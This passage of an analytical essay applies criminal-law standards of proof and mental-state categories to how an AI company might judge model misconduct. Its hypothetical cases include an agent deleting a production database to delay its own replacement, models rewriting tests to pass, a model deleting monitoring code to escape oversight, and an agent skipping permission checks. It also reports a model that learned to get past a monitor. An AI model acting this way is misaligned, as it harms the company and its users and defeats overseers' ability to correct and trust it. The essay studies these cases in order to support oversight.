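Epps argues that following Blackstone's ratio may not be better even for the innocent. He accepts that anyone deciding a single case might strongly prefer to free a guilty person rather than punish an innocent one. But whoever designs a system has to consider how people will respond to it. If a strict standard lets more criminals go free, crime may rise, and with it the number of arrests and trials. Suppose courts hold 1,000 trials and wrongly convict the defendant in 2 percent of them, or 20 cases. If a stricter standard halves that rate but the number of trials rises to 2,500, courts will wrongly convict 25 people. Legislators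 may also lengthen sentences to make up for the lower chance of conviction, and innocent people who are convicted will serve those longer sentences too. They may also face more stigma after release, because the public believes that courts hardly ever convict the wrong person.

*The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle* (Bronsteen and Masur, 2015) gives the best reply, based on research into how prison affects well-being. Prisoners adapt, so the tenth year is much less bad than the first. After release, they struggle to find work and rebuild relationships, and many have chronic illnesses, but these problems are almost as severe after one year inside as after ten. Most of the harm therefore comes from going to prison at all. An innocent defendant is far better off under the Blackstone principle if it makes him 25 percent less likely to go to prison, even if it lengthens any prison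 sentence he receives in proportion. Some innocent people also benefit because the principle keeps prosecutors from charging them.

In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), Epps accepts that critics have given good reasons to think his accounting is incomplete and one-sided, and says it would be premature to change the justice system based on it. He still defends the narrower claim that intuitions about one case can't justify a rule for all of them. He also complains that Johnson, one of those critics, ignores the possibility that total false convictions rise. Bronsteen and Masur admit that their evidence wouldn't necessarily support the principle if that happened, but they consider it utterly uncertain whether the principle increases crime. On the evidence either side offers, the principle's defenders have the stronger argument about sentences, and the argument about crime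 remains unsettled.

The reply about prison doesn't transfer easily to AI models. It works because a short prison sentence does nearly as much lasting damage as a long one. A company can restrict a model for a week and then restore its permissions, and if the only loss was a week of slower work, a short restriction does much less harm than a long one. A company can therefore accept wrongly restricting harmless models more often than a criminal court can accept convicting innocent people, at least when the company can undo the restriction.

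### Turning the ratio round

A reader worried about AI safety may want to reverse Blackstone's ratio and restrict ten harmless models rather than miss one dangerous one. The reversal has an unpleasant history. Volokh reports a remark, supposedly by Bismarck, that it is better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape. Feliks Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, preferred executing ten innocent people to letting one guilty person escape. But restricting a model is much less serious than executing a person, and Stephen's other remark about the maxim, "Everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing", could support the reversal if a misaligned model can do enough damage.

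The reversed ratio makes sense as a weight. It treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false finding, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the first batch of incidents, the company would act on both strong and medium evidence and make 100 false findings and 10 misses. That this is also ten to one is a coincidence. In the second batch, even weak evidence leaves a 10 percent chance of misalignment, so the company would act on all 1,000 incidents, with 500 false findings and no misses. If the weight is right, this policy does less total harm than not acting on weak evidence. Counting a false finding as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, the totals are 500 units for acting on every incident and about 556 for leaving out those with weak evidence.

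It is hard to know the right weight, and nobody can choose it without first defining "restricted". Ten to one may be far too low if the restriction only requires a user to approve destructive commands, and far too high if the company has to withdraw the model from every customer.

When treated as a count of errors, the reversed ratio fails for the same reason as the original. Suppose the company acts only on strong evidence in the first batch, and makes 3 false findings and misses 40 misaligned incidents. A ratio of ten false findings for every miss would require 400 false findings. The company could reach that number by restricting another 397 models that had only made mistakes. It could then report that it had met its safety target, even though all 40 misaligned models would still be in use.

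The reversed ratio is hardest to judge as a moral priority. Blackstone's version draws much of its force from the wrong a state does when it punishes an innocent person, and whether anyone can wrong a model in that way is a separate question. The reversed version needs a different justification, based on the harm a missed model might do to people. Laudan offers one for criminal courts in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008). He rejects the Blackstone ratio as a way of setting the standard of proof, and proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with her risk of becoming the victim of someone who was falsely acquitted. An AI company would compare what users lose when it restricts a harmless model with what they and others risk when it clears a dangerous one. That comparison may well justify leaning towards restriction,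 but it doesn't establish how far, and a ratio of ten to one has no more support here than it had when Blackstone used it in 1769.

A low standard also invites abuse. The Big Questions' *n Guilty Men* (2010), a blog post that shares its title with Volokh's survey, rejects the reversed ratio for courts because unscrupulous police and prosecutors would invent charges against people they disliked. Within a company, a manager could similarly stop a rival team's project by flagging a few ambiguous incidents.

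People may also mistake a restriction for a verdict. With the 9 percent threshold, the company acts on 190 incidents in the first batch, 100 of them mistakenly. If it announced that it had found 190 misaligned actions, more than half of those findings would be wrong. It could restrict all 190 models as a precaution, but it should call the restrictions precautionary and keep the word "misaligned" for cases that meet a much higher standard.

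## Probability, weight of evidence and proof from statistics alone

Courts sometimes refuse to make a finding even when its probability is above the threshold they normally apply, so a company that wants to keep the word "misaligned" for well-proved cases may need to require more than a high probability. In February 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and drove on before she could get a clear look at it. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company that ran a bus line along the street, because most of the buses there would have been its own. She lost, as the philosopher Martin Smith describes in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* The state's highest court accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favoured her claim but said this was not enough, even though a preponderance of the evidence is supposed to require only that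 a claim be more likely than not.

### The rodeo and the prison yard

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, invented a case that rests on statistics alone, now known as the gatecrasher paradox. A rodeo has 1,000 people in its seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is 0.501, so the organisers should win on a preponderance of the evidence. They should also win against everyone else in the seats, and could collect 1,000 admission fees while conceding that 499 people had already paid. Cohen called this an "absurd injustice".

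The problem in the rodeo case, where the probability is 0.501, also arises at much higher probabilities. In a case devised by the law professor Charles Nesson, 25 identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with a guard. A distant witness sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The hidden prisoner then rejoins the group, and a prosecutor charges one of the 25 at random. The probability of guilt is 24/25, or 96 percent, which is above the 90 percent that judges in the *Judicature* survey gave on average for reasonable doubt. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* reports wide agreement that the court must acquit.

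Courts are much more willing to rely on other evidence than on statistics alone, even when the other evidence is no more reliable. Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)*, a set of teaching materials, quotes Nesson's observation that a case with only two prisoners in the yard might go to a jury if some further evidence pointed to the defendant. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) argues that the criminal standard forbids an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt" in a particular case. His argument is a good description of courts' refusal to convict on statistics alone, but it doesn't explain why they refuse.

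### What the figures might lack

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, look for the explanation outside the law. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw is over, but you haven't heard the result. You almost certainly lost, but you don't know that you did. Now suppose your ticket had better odds, but a newspaper has printed a different winning number. Even if the chance that you won, allowing for misprints, is again one in a million, you know that you lost. The difference is that if you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your number, and you would have believed it.

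Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. A finding against A is not sensitive, because the court would have had the same figures and made the same finding if he had paid. An eyewitness who says she saw him climb the fence would probably not have said so if he had paid.

They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they argue, would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They distrust bare statistics for a practical reason, the effect on incentives. In their example, John is outside a stadium where 98 percent of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict on that figure alone, they will convict him whether or not he buys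 a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

Smith objects that a court often cannot tell whether its evidence is sensitive. A witness may truthfully say that she saw a company's bus, but hate the company so much that she would have blamed it even if the bus had been another company's. Her testimony is not sensitive, yet a court that knows nothing of her grudge can reasonably rely on it. Conversely, sensitive evidence can seem insufficient for a conviction. Suppose Joe is one of 100 people who carry televisions out of a looted shop, and only one of them paid. If Joe stole on impulse and would otherwise have left without a television, the evidence against him is sensitive. It still seems wrong to convict him just because 99 of the 100 people stole.

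Smith's own test is whether an error in the finding would need explaining. If an eyewitness wrongly identifies a bus, there must be some reason. Perhaps she lied or hallucinated, or another company had copied the logo. If Joe turns out to be the one honest customer, nothing more needs explaining, because somebody had to be. Smith says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" when the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. A court can check this using only the evidence before it. Smith proposes requiring normic support as well as a probability threshold, so it would never make a finding easier.

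DNA evidence is the main difficulty for this account. Police sometimes search a database and find a match with someone who has no other known link to the crime. An innocent person might match by chance, which is extremely unlikely but needs no special explanation. Smith's test would therefore rule out convictions based on such a match alone, though some courts have allowed convictions on little more. He leaves open whether to reject those convictions or his test. Enoch and colleagues also object that nobody has a good account of what "calls for explanation" means.

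A different worry is that the evidence may be incomplete, which a probability of guilt does not show. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, roughly how much of it there is, from how strongly it favours one side. The case of Sally Clark, a British mother tried for murdering her two baby sons, shows the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports a reconstruction by Fenton and Neil, who modelled how the pieces of evidence depended on one another. In their model, the evidence at trial raised the probability of guilt from about 8 to 70 percent, and new evidence that one of the boys had been ill reduced it to less than half a percent.

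Weight explains why a court should be suspicious of organisers who offer a headcount when they could have offered camera footage. It explains Cohen's rodeo less well, because no better evidence can exist there and the finding still seems unjust. The book chapter *Weight of Evidence* shows that scholars also disagree about how to measure weight.

Ronald Allen thinks that fact-finders compare explanations instead of calculating probabilities, and he and Michael Pardo developed this view into a theory called relative plausibility. The theory fits the rodeo case quite well, since the organisers have no account of what A did. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) similarly suggests that a verdict based only on numbers seems especially unfair when the plaintiff has no coherent story. But the best explanation may be more likely to be wrong than right. If investigators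 assign a 40 percent probability to misalignment and 20 percent to each of three kinds of confusion, misalignment is the best single explanation, but it is more likely that the model was confused.

### The probabilist's reply

A probabilist, who treats standards of proof as probabilities, can accept that these verdicts feel unjust and still defend some of them. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro considers a version of the bus case in which the company is 80 percent likely to be responsible. He argues that finding for the injured person minimises the risk of an unjust decision. In 100 such cases, courts would make about 20 mistakes by always holding the company liable and about 80 by always refusing. The 80 people wrongly denied compensation would have good reason to object to losing their cases because of a theory of knowledge.

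It is also not obvious that bare statistics can never prove guilt. Ross presents scenarios with several incriminating statistical sources as a puzzle for the view that courts should reject bare statistical evidence. If one statistic can never prove guilt, it is hard to explain why several together could.

Edward Cheng's version of probabilism comes closer to the usual intuition. He would have courts compare how probable the evidence is on each side's account. In the rodeo case, the headcount and A's presence in the seats are equally likely whether or not he paid, so the evidence favours neither side and the organisers lose. Allen and Stein object that Cheng's rule ignores how much more probable the evidence is on the winning side's account. The rule also leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with, which can matter a lot.

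The probabilist has the better argument when someone must choose between two actions and can't get more evidence, because refusing to act also harms people. But a finding is a statement about what a particular person did. In 1940 a Massachusetts judge, quoted by Cohen, said that a civil court needs "actual belief" in a claim, and that even if most cars on the road were coloured, this wouldn't prove that an undescribed car was coloured.

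### Figures about a family of models

Suppose a model's program passes all its tests, but the record of how the model wrote it is incomplete. Models of this family cheat in 60 percent of such tasks (an invented figure). If the company treats that as proof by a preponderance, it must find cheating in this task and in every similar task with an incomplete record. With 1,000 such tasks, it would make about 400 false findings. Like the rodeo figures, the 60 percent would be the same if this model had worked honestly.

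A case can rest on purely statistical evidence even when the record of the model's actions is complete. According to Ross, this happens if even one essential claim has no other support. For example, the record may prove that the model rewrote a test its program had failed. But if the only evidence that it knew this was forbidden is that models of its family usually know, the finding that it knew is still purely statistical.

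Investigators get evidence about the case itself by testing what changes this model's action in this run. They might restart the run just before the model rewrote the test, with the rule against editing tests stated more plainly. If the model now leaves the test alone, it may have misunderstood the original instruction. If it rewrites the test again, a misunderstanding becomes less likely. Unlike the 60 percent figure for the model's family, this result depends on what caused the model's action in this run.

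Investigators would repeat the test many times, so this result may also be a percentage, but that doesn't make it a bare statistic. Smith discusses a Michigan case in which a court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. He argues that the logo wasn't purely statistical evidence despite the 90 percent figure, because a Hertz logo on another owner's truck would need explaining.

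The comparison with the rodeo is weaker when the 60 percent comes from the same model rather than its relatives, because copies of a model share the same trained network, while spectators at a rodeo are strangers. Figures for that exact model are more like evidence of a person's character, which Enoch and colleagues describe as a kind of statistical evidence about one individual. Criminal courts have traditionally excluded character evidence when deciding guilt but typically admit it when choosing a sentence. A company could use a model's past record to decide what to do about the model without treating that record as proof of what happened in one run.

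For some decisions the population figure is all the company needs. If it is about to give this family another 1,000 tasks, it can expect about 600 cases of cheating and should decide now whether people will check the finished programs. Suppose a check costs 1 unit whether or not the model cheated, and prevents a loss of 10 units if it did. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of cheating is above 10 percent, and here it is 60 percent. Checking every program doesn't accuse any particular model. Enoch and colleagues similarly think it is rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record, and note that relying on statistics to take precautions may not even seem suspicious.

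Their point about incentives still applies to the engineers who train the models. If the company restricts every model according to the family's figure, a team that trains an honest model gains nothing from its work, just as John gains nothing by buying a ticket. The company can avoid this by measuring new models separately and lifting the checks on those that do well.

### Findings with several parts

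A finding often combines several claims. To find that a model deleted its monitoring code to escape oversight, investigators may need to establish that it deleted the code, that it knew the developer would object, and that its goal was to escape oversight. Suppose the logs make the deletion certain, and the evidence gives the knowledge and the goal a probability of 0.7 each. If these two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Each element passes a threshold of 0.5, but the whole accusation is slightly more likely to be false than true. If the deletion also had a probability of only 0.7, and were independent of the other two, the probability of all three would be about 0.34.

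Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox. It arises because courts ask whether the plaintiff has proved each element, rather than the whole claim. Applying the threshold to the whole claim would avoid the paradox, but Allen and Brian Leiter object that the proof needed for each element would then depend on how many there are. To reach 0.5 overall, two equally probable independent elements need about 0.71 each, and four need about 0.84 each. In some countries theft has more elements than murder, so prosecutors would have to prove each element of theft more strongly than each element of murder.

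That seems a serious objection to a criminal code but less of a problem for an AI company. The threshold formula compares losses that depend on whether the whole claim is true, so the company should use the probability of the whole claim, which is lower when the accusation has more parts that could be wrong. The company can also make a narrower accusation. In this example, the probability is 0.7 that the model deleted the code knowing the developer would object, and doing that is misaligned whatever the model's goal was. The probability falls to 0.49 only if the company also claims that the goal was to escape oversight.

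But knowledge and goals are often not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes probability models in which evidence for one part of a story raises the probability of the rest. If the probability that a model knew the developer would object is 0.7, and the probability that it wanted to escape oversight given that knowledge is 0.9, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. But investigators need evidence for the 0.9, because a model might knowingly break a rule just to finish its task.

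### Running the model again

Cohen also objected to treating a juror's confidence as the odds she would accept on a bet. He argued that a bet is sensible only if there is some way to find out who won. In a trial, "There is no time machine to take us back into the past," and the court must decide even when there is no more evidence to consider.

AI companies are often in a better position because they can run the model again. The new runs show what the model tends to do in that situation, but they can't show with certainty why it acted as it did in the original run, so Cohen's bet remains unsettled. Still, investigators with little evidence can often collect more before making a finding, while the company keeps any urgent restriction in place.

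The number of runs affects the weight of the evidence even when the percentage stays the same. If a model repeats the action in 7 out of 10 runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 35 to 93 percent. If it does so in 700 out of 1,000, the interval is about 67 to 73 percent. A company with the first result shouldn't report 70 percent as if it had the second, especially if it could complete the additional runs in an afternoon.

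More runs of one test reduce the effect of chance but can't correct a fault in the test. If the reworded instruction also made the model suspect it was being tested, a thousand runs would all have that flaw. Fenton and Neil make a similar point about two security cameras aimed at the same spot. If a lookalike fools the first camera, he will probably fool the second, so its recording adds little. Investigators with a limited budget will often learn more from a different test than from another hundred runs of the same one.

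## The mental states a finding can assert

Investigators need to decide what they are trying to prove before they choose a test. "The model intended it" might mean that the model wanted the harm, that it foresaw the harm and went ahead for another reason, or that it saw some risk of harm and took it. Each claim needs different evidence, and a company may want to respond to each differently.

American criminal law once used many overlapping terms for guilty states of mind, including "malicious", "wanton" and "wilful". The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 that many states have partly adopted, reduced them to four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence (section 2.02).

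### Four levels of fault

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent deletes a large database that the company's online shop still uses, and the shop goes offline for a day. Agents in very different states of mind could have issued the same delete command.

A person acts **purposely** towards a result if causing it is his conscious object. Here, the agent wants the shop to go offline, because engineers busy repairing it will postpone replacing the agent with a newer model.

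**Knowledge.** A person acts knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result. The agent has read that the shop runs on this database and expects an outage, but its only goal is to lower the bill, and that goal would be met equally well if the shop kept working.

**Recklessness.** A person acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The database is named "orders_old", but the agent notices that something connected to it last night. The agent estimates about a 30 percent chance that the shop still needs the database, and deletes it anyway because checking would take time.

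**Negligence.** A person is negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. The agent relies on the name and never considers that something might be using the database. A careful engineer would have checked the connection log first.

For recklessness and negligence, the code also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so taking a risk isn't always a fault. A 30 percent chance of an outage might be worth taking if the disk were about to fill up and crash all the company's systems. The agent would be innocent if the company's own inventory listed the database as retired and nothing the agent could see suggested otherwise.

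The code applies these levels separately to each element of an offence. This matters because the agent deleted the database on purpose in every version, including the innocent one. The versions differ only in the agent's attitude to the outage and to the company's wishes. An agent could even want the outage without being misaligned, if it believed the company had asked it to test how the shop copes with a failure.

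Recklessness doesn't fit well under either misaligned actions or mistakes. An agent that thinks the company might well object, but acts without asking, hasn't knowingly gone against anyone's wishes, nor has it simply misunderstood them. A company should probably record such cases separately, because putting them in either category would hide a common and fixable kind of failure.

Under the code, proof of a more serious level also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. Suppose investigators assign a probability of 10 percent to purpose, 25 percent to knowledge without purpose, 35 percent to recklessness, 20 percent to negligence and 10 percent to no fault at all. The probability that the agent was at least reckless is 10 + 25 + 35, or 70 percent, but the probability that it knew there would be an outage is 10 + 25, or 35 percent. On a preponderance of the evidence, the company could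 find that the agent was at least reckless, but not that it knew there would be an outage.

These percentages are easy to confuse with the agent's own estimates of risk. If investigators were 95 percent sure that the reckless agent thought an outage was 30 percent likely, they would have very strong proof of recklessness and almost none of knowledge.

### Wilful blindness

An agent might deliberately avoid learning a fact. Criminal courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness for people who do this, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, had bought a fryer made by its French rival SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. He found no infringement,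 and Pentalpha sold the fryers to American companies.

The legal question was whether Pentalpha knew that its customers' sales would infringe SEB's patent. The U.S. Supreme Court said that appeal courts agreed on two requirements for wilful blindness: the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court found enough evidence of both. It rejected a lower court's looser test, which required only indifference to a known risk, because wilful blindness has to be narrower than recklessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the case was the first in which the Court held that proof of wilful blindness can substitute for proof of actual knowledge. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that courts shouldn't extend a statute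 by analogy.

Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code covers some of the same people but doesn't require avoidance. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't exist. Suppose our agent is 90 percent sure that the shop uses the database and deletes it without further thought. It knew under section 2.02(7), if 90 percent is a high probability, but it wasn't wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*, because it took no step to avoid finding out. If its plan had also included a command to list active connections, and it had removed the command because a positive result would have obliged it to ask for permission, it would meet both tests.

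The exception for actual belief protects an agent that reasons badly from a finding of knowledge. Most engineers might conclude from the same logs that the database was in use. But if the agent really concluded that the connections came from an automatic backup, it didn't know the database was in use, though it may still have been negligent.

The doctrine of wilful blindness is perhaps most useful for questions of permission. An agent that avoids asking because it expects the answer "no" never learns for certain that the company objects, so under a strict reading of "knew", it did not know. But its behaviour suggests that it would also avoid other checks on its actions, so a company's policy could reasonably count wilful blindness as knowledge. The case is weaker for an agent that skips the question only to save time, and software that forces it to ask may be enough.

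### A definition that needs no inner life

The four levels describe what a person has in mind, and a language model may not have anything in mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that does not depend on whether it does. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

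Suppose the lower storage bill is worth 10 units to our agent, and deleting the database takes 1 unit of effort. Deleting it is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- **Guarantee the saving.** The storage supplier has already cut its price, so the bill will fall anyway. Leaving the database alone is now worth 10, which is at least as good as the 9 from deleting it. The agent therefore intended the saving.
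- **Guarantee the outage.** The shop will go offline tonight for some other reason. Leaving the database alone is still worth 0, so the agent still prefers to delete it. It therefore didn't intend the outage.

For an agent that wants the outage and doesn't care about the bill, both answers are reversed.

The formal version compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation, instead of single actions. An agent that followed policy π intended an outcome if there was some alternative policy π′ for which

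expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcome fixed as π would have produced it

Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition, which excludes irrelevant side effects. They allow sets because agents often have several reasons for acting. If the saving and the outage are worth 5 units each, deleting the database is again worth 9. If only one outcome were guaranteed, leaving the database in place would be worth 5, so the agent would still delete it. If both were guaranteed, leaving it would be worth 10, so the agent would not delete it. The agent therefore intended both outcomes, but an investigator who guaranteed them one at a time would conclude that it intended neither.

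The result also depends on how investigators describe the outcome. The agent erased the data as a means of lowering the bill. If the data had disappeared from the disk anyway, the agent would have had no reason to delete it, so it intended the erasure but not the outage. A report that the model "intended to destroy company data" could be true but very misleading.

This definition corresponds roughly to purpose and deliberately excludes known side-effects. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under this definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, however, Bob would have destroyed the car knowingly, and the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law,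 treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as if he had desired it. An AI company that tested only for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense would miss every agent that knowingly causes harm only as a side-effect of pursuing another goal.

### Applying the definition to language models

Investigators usually can't directly observe how much a model values an outcome, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. An agent intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed in advance. They apply this definition to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and continued to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason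 for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

The same approach was tried on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that its first answer was meant to get the user medical help.

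The definition worked less well in a third example. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Perhaps it hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Or perhaps it had recognised them all along, and the extra sentence led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach him.

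With a language model, investigators usually guarantee an outcome by adding words to the prompt, but those words may also change what the model believes or wants. If we tell our agent that the supplier has cut its price, it might stop deleting because it no longer needs the saving, or because the message reminded it to be careful with company systems.

The behavioural definition agrees with the utility-based one only if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its situation and never switches policy without a strict gain. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 might come close, but say it is unclear how far this assumption holds for language models. The definition is also so broad that a thermostat that stops heating a warm room would count as intending the warmth. This is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the thermostat knew anything. The definition doesn't by itself test whether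 a system knew what its developer wanted.

### Doing without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so companies might escape liability under rules that require intent by using a program instead of a person. The law already has two ways to deal with this without establishing what a program actually intended. It can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intentions and require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care. For example, if a chatbot invents a list of crimes that someone never committed, a court should treat it like a defective product and ask whether its designers were careless, rather than whether the chatbot was malicious.

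Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the law's reason for examining human mental states doesn't apply to AI programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state can't punish someone for making threats unless he had some understanding that his words were threatening. As in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Court feared that people would otherwise censor their own lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and isn't frightened into silence, so there is nothing to weigh against the harm it does.

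This is persuasive about who should pay. The shop loses the same sales whether the agent wanted the outage or never thought about it, and the company that deployed the agent should pay the same either way. But the company also has to decide what to do with the agent. If it presumed that the agent intended every foreseeable outage, it would treat the agent that wanted to avoid replacement like the one that misread a file name, although the two need different remedies.

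Other proposals keep a role for intent but infer it from an AI system's observable behaviour. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses goal-directed behaviour as a stand-in for intent, and predictive ability as a stand-in for foresight, to trace responsibility to the humans who built and used the system.

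In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the ratings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the score, and averaging hides distinctions that matter to a finding about mental state. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which puts it in the second-highest of their five levels, even though it couldn't have knowingly caused anything without foresight. The score may help a company decide how closely to supervise a system, but it can't establish what the system intended in a particular incident.

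### Too many beliefs fit the same action

A more troubling objection comes from researchers who do want to know what models believe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked what it would take to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. Such a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of these examples, because the labels depend on the model's beliefs and goals.

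We usually infer an agent's beliefs from its goals, or the reverse. For example, we know that dogs want food, so when a dog watches unattended food, we can guess what it believes about its chances of getting it. With language models, researchers are often unsure of both the goal and the belief. Our agent may have deleted the database because it believed the database was unused and wanted to save money. The deletion fits equally well with the agent believing that the shop depended on the database and wanting to take the shop offline.

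Smith and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, with no awareness of why. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

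Beliefs are also much less stable in language models than in people. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They think its belief about its own identity may really have changed, so its false claim to be Qwen may have been honest. When a prompt made Gemini a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, it wrote stage directions for itself. With prompts of this kind, it almost always went back to being Gemini when told to stop role-playing, so the false statements it made in the role may have been fiction.

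These problems are worst in conversation, where a model's only actions are its words. Investigators have more evidence when an agent deletes a database, because its actions can contradict its statements. If it reports that the database was unused, but copied the shop's settings to a safe place just before deleting it, the copying is good evidence that it expected an outage. These problems affect findings of negligence least, since those mostly depend on what information was available and what a careful engineer would have done with it. They affect findings of purpose most, because investigators have to choose among possible goals.

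### Reasoning backwards from the harm

Knowing the outcome makes these mental states harder to judge. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns that investigators can't infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. If nobody specified in advance what the developer wanted, people can later describe almost any bad result as "unintended". He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

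People find that rule hard to follow. Großmann cites a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in which participants considered whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking them.

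Großmann writes about whether a system meets a target, but hindsight can also distort judgments about what the system had in mind. Investigators who know that the shop went offline will probably overestimate how obvious the risk was. They may then conclude that the agent must have seen it, and find recklessness or even knowledge where there was only negligence. If the agent thought an outage was 30 percent likely, the outage doesn't show that its real estimate was 90 percent. The bias also works in the other direction, because a company that investigates only outages will miss an agent that took the same gamble with a database nobody needed, even though that agent was just as reckless.

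The company can reduce the problem by writing down in advance which actions need approval, so nobody has to reconstruct its wishes after an incident. It could also show the record up to the deletion to someone who doesn't know what happened next, and ask that person how likely an outage seems.

### Motives as predictions

The best reply to the sceptics is to require only that a motive help explain a model's behaviour across many situations, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* does. Smith and colleagues take a similar view of mental states in general from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. They therefore don't think the search for beliefs is hopeless, but they do think one action seldom settles whether a system has a particular belief.

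On this view, the claim "the agent wanted to avoid replacement" predicts what else the agent will do. It will also delay updates that have nothing to do with storage, and it will leave the database alone if the company cancels the replacement. The claim "the agent wanted a lower bill" predicts that it will delete other large files and stop once the bill is low enough. If the first claim correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in five situations, it is a better explanation than five separate accidents. If investigators have to add a new exception for each situation, the claim predicts nothing and they should drop it.

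This also makes underdetermination less of a problem. Smith and colleagues point out that even human beliefs are not perfectly exact. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, if two descriptions of an agent's motive make the same predictions in every situation that matters, the company can choose a remedy without deciding between them.

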